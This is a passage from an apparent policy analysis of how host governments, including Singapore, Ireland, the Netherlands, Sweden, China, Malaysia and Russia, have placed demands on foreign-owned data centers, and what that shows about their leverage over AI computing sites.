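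### Limits on new sites in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Unlike the UAE, Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands had more companies wanting to build data centers than their grids or land could support, so their governments could refuse some and set conditions for the rest.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones were using about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 it invited bids for a small amount of new capacity, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders: Microsoft, the American company Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a partnership between the Australian company AirTrunk and ByteDance. For every watt their computers used, the winners could use no more than 0.3 watts for cooling and everything else. Singapore also judged bids on what they would add to its economy. Existing sites, which had more than ten times as much capacity, kept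 running, and the government later set a target for them to reach similar efficiency within about ten years.

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had already said it did not expect to connect new ones around Dublin before 2028. In December 2025, the energy regulator published a policy requiring each new data center to provide generators or batteries that can match its own demand and also supply power to the wider market. After a grace period, a new data center must also cover 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable power from Ireland. Data centers that already had connections kept them.

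In 2022 the Dutch government stopped most new hyperscale data centers, defined as sites of more than 10 hectares that use at least 70 megawatts. Meta dropped its plan for a very large one in the town of Zeewolde that year after local and national opposition. The Dutch saved land and electricity but gained nothing from Meta, which could build elsewhere. The government later made the limits permanent, with exceptions for two areas in the north. Google and Microsoft already had large data centers in those areas, so the policy protected the existing sites and left them some room to grow.

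The limits probably made existing sites in all three countries more valuable, so the governments could have demanded more from the companies already there. Instead they put nearly all the new demands on newcomers, probably in part because they wanted reliable grids and had no quarrel with the companies or their home states. Existing sites also had contracts and permits that courts would have upheld.

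### New terms for running sites

Sweden did raise the cost of running data centers. In 2017 it had cut their electricity tax to 0.6 öre per kilowatt-hour, a tiny fraction of the normal rate, to attract foreign companies. It ended the discount in July 2023, and the tax rose to between about 30 and 40 öre, depending on the region. For a site drawing 100 megawatts around the clock:

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × about 0.35 kronor ≈ 300 million kronor, or nearly $30 million a year

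Sweden got more money from data centers by passing a tax law, without having to threaten anyone. Some cryptocurrency miners, who spend most of their revenue on electricity, were in serious trouble. Meta, which has run a large data center in the northern city of Luleå since 2013, paid the tax and stayed, as the hold-up argument predicts. At the revenue assumed in the Carnegie model, the extra tax would take little more than 1% of what a new AI site earns.

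China went much further in 2017. Chinese law did not let foreign companies own or run some of the technology used in cloud services, which Amazon already offered in Beijing through a local partner, Sinnet. Amazon sold Sinnet part of the hardware for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, and kept its software and other intellectual property. So a host can obtain hardware in a running data center without seizing it. Few other countries could do the same, because Amazon stood to lose access to the Chinese market, which was worth far more than the servers.

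When computers are easy to move, their owners can leave if the host government demands more, as many cryptocurrency miners did in Kazakhstan. Miners had rushed there after China banned mining in 2021, and by that August the country had about 18% of the computing power behind Bitcoin. The extra demand for electricity contributed to power shortages. In January 2022 the grid company cut the miners off for days, and the government began taxing the electricity they used and later raised the tax. Many miners shut down or took their machines abroad. Mining computers need little more than power and a fan, so their owners could leave much more easily than the owner of a liquid-cooled AI data center. Kazakhstan also wanted the electricity back, so driving miners out was partly its aim.

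### Malaysia

Malaysia's demands on data centers have come from two directions. Some serve its own economy, and others serve the United States.

Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export American AI chips from the country or move them through it. Malaysia introduced the rule after pressure from Washington over chips reaching China, apparently as a concession to the United States. The permit also gives Malaysia a say over whether an American operator can take its own machines out of the country. An operator that wanted to ship racks of chips to Thailand could need Malaysia's approval even where American law required no licence. There is no sign that Malaysia has used the permit this way.

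In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. According to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies planning to build would have to disclose who would operate the site, where it would be and how many AI chips they were bringing in. The minister wanted restricted chips to stay in Malaysia for domestic use. But he declined to investigate Speedmatrix, a local company accused of helping Chinese users get Nvidia chips, because he could not see what law it would have broken if it had bought the chips for its own data centers.

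Days later, the United States announced its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia expected to weaken demand at existing and new data centers (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Johari responded that operators in Malaysia should comply (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. If sunk investment gave a host much power over the home state, Malaysia should have had some by then. It may have bargained in private, but within three days it publicly accepted a rule that threatened a good part of its data center business.

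Malaysia has been firmer with the companies. It raised electricity charges for large users in July 2025, and analysts expected data centers' power bills to rise by 10% to 14%. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that a data center bill should reach the cabinet in 2027. The bill would cover energy and water use and ensure that the investments benefit the local digital economy. A deputy minister told parliament in November that the priority was highly skilled jobs and lasting economic value, according to The Star's *Data centre investments must bring high-skilled jobs, boost AI and cybersecurity* (2026).

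This looks a lot like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but Malaysia will be using the power that Vernon described only if the bill's new duties apply to data centers that are already running. If they apply only to new applicants, it will be doing what Singapore and Ireland did.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused the sharpest break so far between a host and foreign technology companies, but there was little foreign cloud hardware in Russia to seize. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had never opened full cloud regions there. The German software company SAP did have a Russian cloud business, but it closed it in 2022 and let customers choose whether to have their data deleted, returned or moved abroad.

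In March 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia could run out of data storage within about two months, partly because foreign cloud services were leaving. Officials discussed, among other options, taking over computing equipment that departing companies left behind. No large-scale seizure of servers seems to have followed. Russia allowed imports of foreign hardware without the makers' consent, which was probably an easier way to get equipment.

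It treated other foreign assets more harshly. In 2023 the state took temporary control of power plants belonging to the Finnish company Fortum and of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. Companies from "unfriendly" countries that wanted to sell and leave needed official approval, had to accept a large discount and usually had to pay part of the value to the state. From October 2024 the minimum discount was 60% and the payment was 35% of the assessed market value. A seller that bore both would keep:

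100% − 60% − 35% = 5%

Russia made its harshest demands of companies that were already leaving. Few demands have come closer to taking the whole value of an asset that its owner cannot move. By then Russia no longer expected new investment from these companies, and its relations with their home states could hardly get worse.

The closest case to a transfer of AI computing power under this pressure was the sale of Yandex, the Russian search company. In 2024 its parent, which was registered in the Netherlands and listed in New York, sold the Russian business to local investors for about $5 billion, at a discount of at least half. The business included three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, according to figures Yandex gave in 2021. The buyers could keep these running because the engineers who had built them came with the company, whereas a government that seized an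 Amazon data center would have no such staff. Yandex was also a Russian company in everything but its registration, so the sale is weak evidence of how a host would fare with a truly foreign operator.

Google's experience is closer to that case. Bailiffs seized its Russian subsidiary's bank accounts, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022. Google also had servers inside Russian telecoms networks that stored popular YouTube videos close to viewers. When YouTube became very slow in 2024, the state telecoms company Rostelecom blamed Google for no longer maintaining and expanding them. A senior member of parliament then described the slowdown as deliberate pressure on Google. Whatever its cause, the slowdown did not make Google give in, and the servers were of little use to Russia without Google's cooperation.

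No government is publicly known to have seized a foreign company's AI data center. A case could have gone unnoticed, because nobody seems to keep a systematic list of such disputes and a small one might appear only in local court records.

### Why the pattern is hard to read

Host governments have made most of their demands before construction. This timing fits the limited-time view but is weak evidence for it, because it also fits the other two answers. Someone who thinks a host has no power over a finished data center can still expect a country with spare electricity to get good terms from companies that need it.

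Running sites are a better test, and neither of the opposed answers fits them very well. Sweden raised its tax without losing Meta, and China obtained Amazon's hardware, so hosts do not lose all their leverage once a site is running. But no clear case has come to light of a government using a running site to win a diplomatic concession from the United States, as one might expect if these sites gave hosts power over it. The visible gains from running sites have been money and local control, which hosts won from companies.

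Russia was able to take so much because it had stopped caring about future business. A host government could reach that point whether the chips are new or old, so leverage may not depend mainly on the age of the equipment.

The record is biased towards demands that governments make in public. Taxes and permits are recorded in laws and official notices. But if a minister quietly tells an operator that its grid connection is under review, and then gets cheap computing time for the national university, that leaves almost no public record. Many contracts are secret too, as are most of the terms in Abu Dhabi. The most successful threats might be missing from the record, but the lack of recorded threats could also mean that hosts never made any.

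There is also no evidence yet on some stages, such as a host and an operator renegotiating over a large AI campus with worn-out chips and a valuable power connection. Companies began building most of today's large AI data centers after 2022, and many foreign ones have only just opened or are still under construction. If operators keep chips for four to six years, few of these sites will have replaced all their original chips before 2029.

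The UAE may provide an earlier test. If G42 is still an Emirati company on April 6, 2027, Washington will have to decide whether to keep supplying it. By then the first 200 megawatts could be running, which would give the UAE a working part of the campus to bargain with for the first time.
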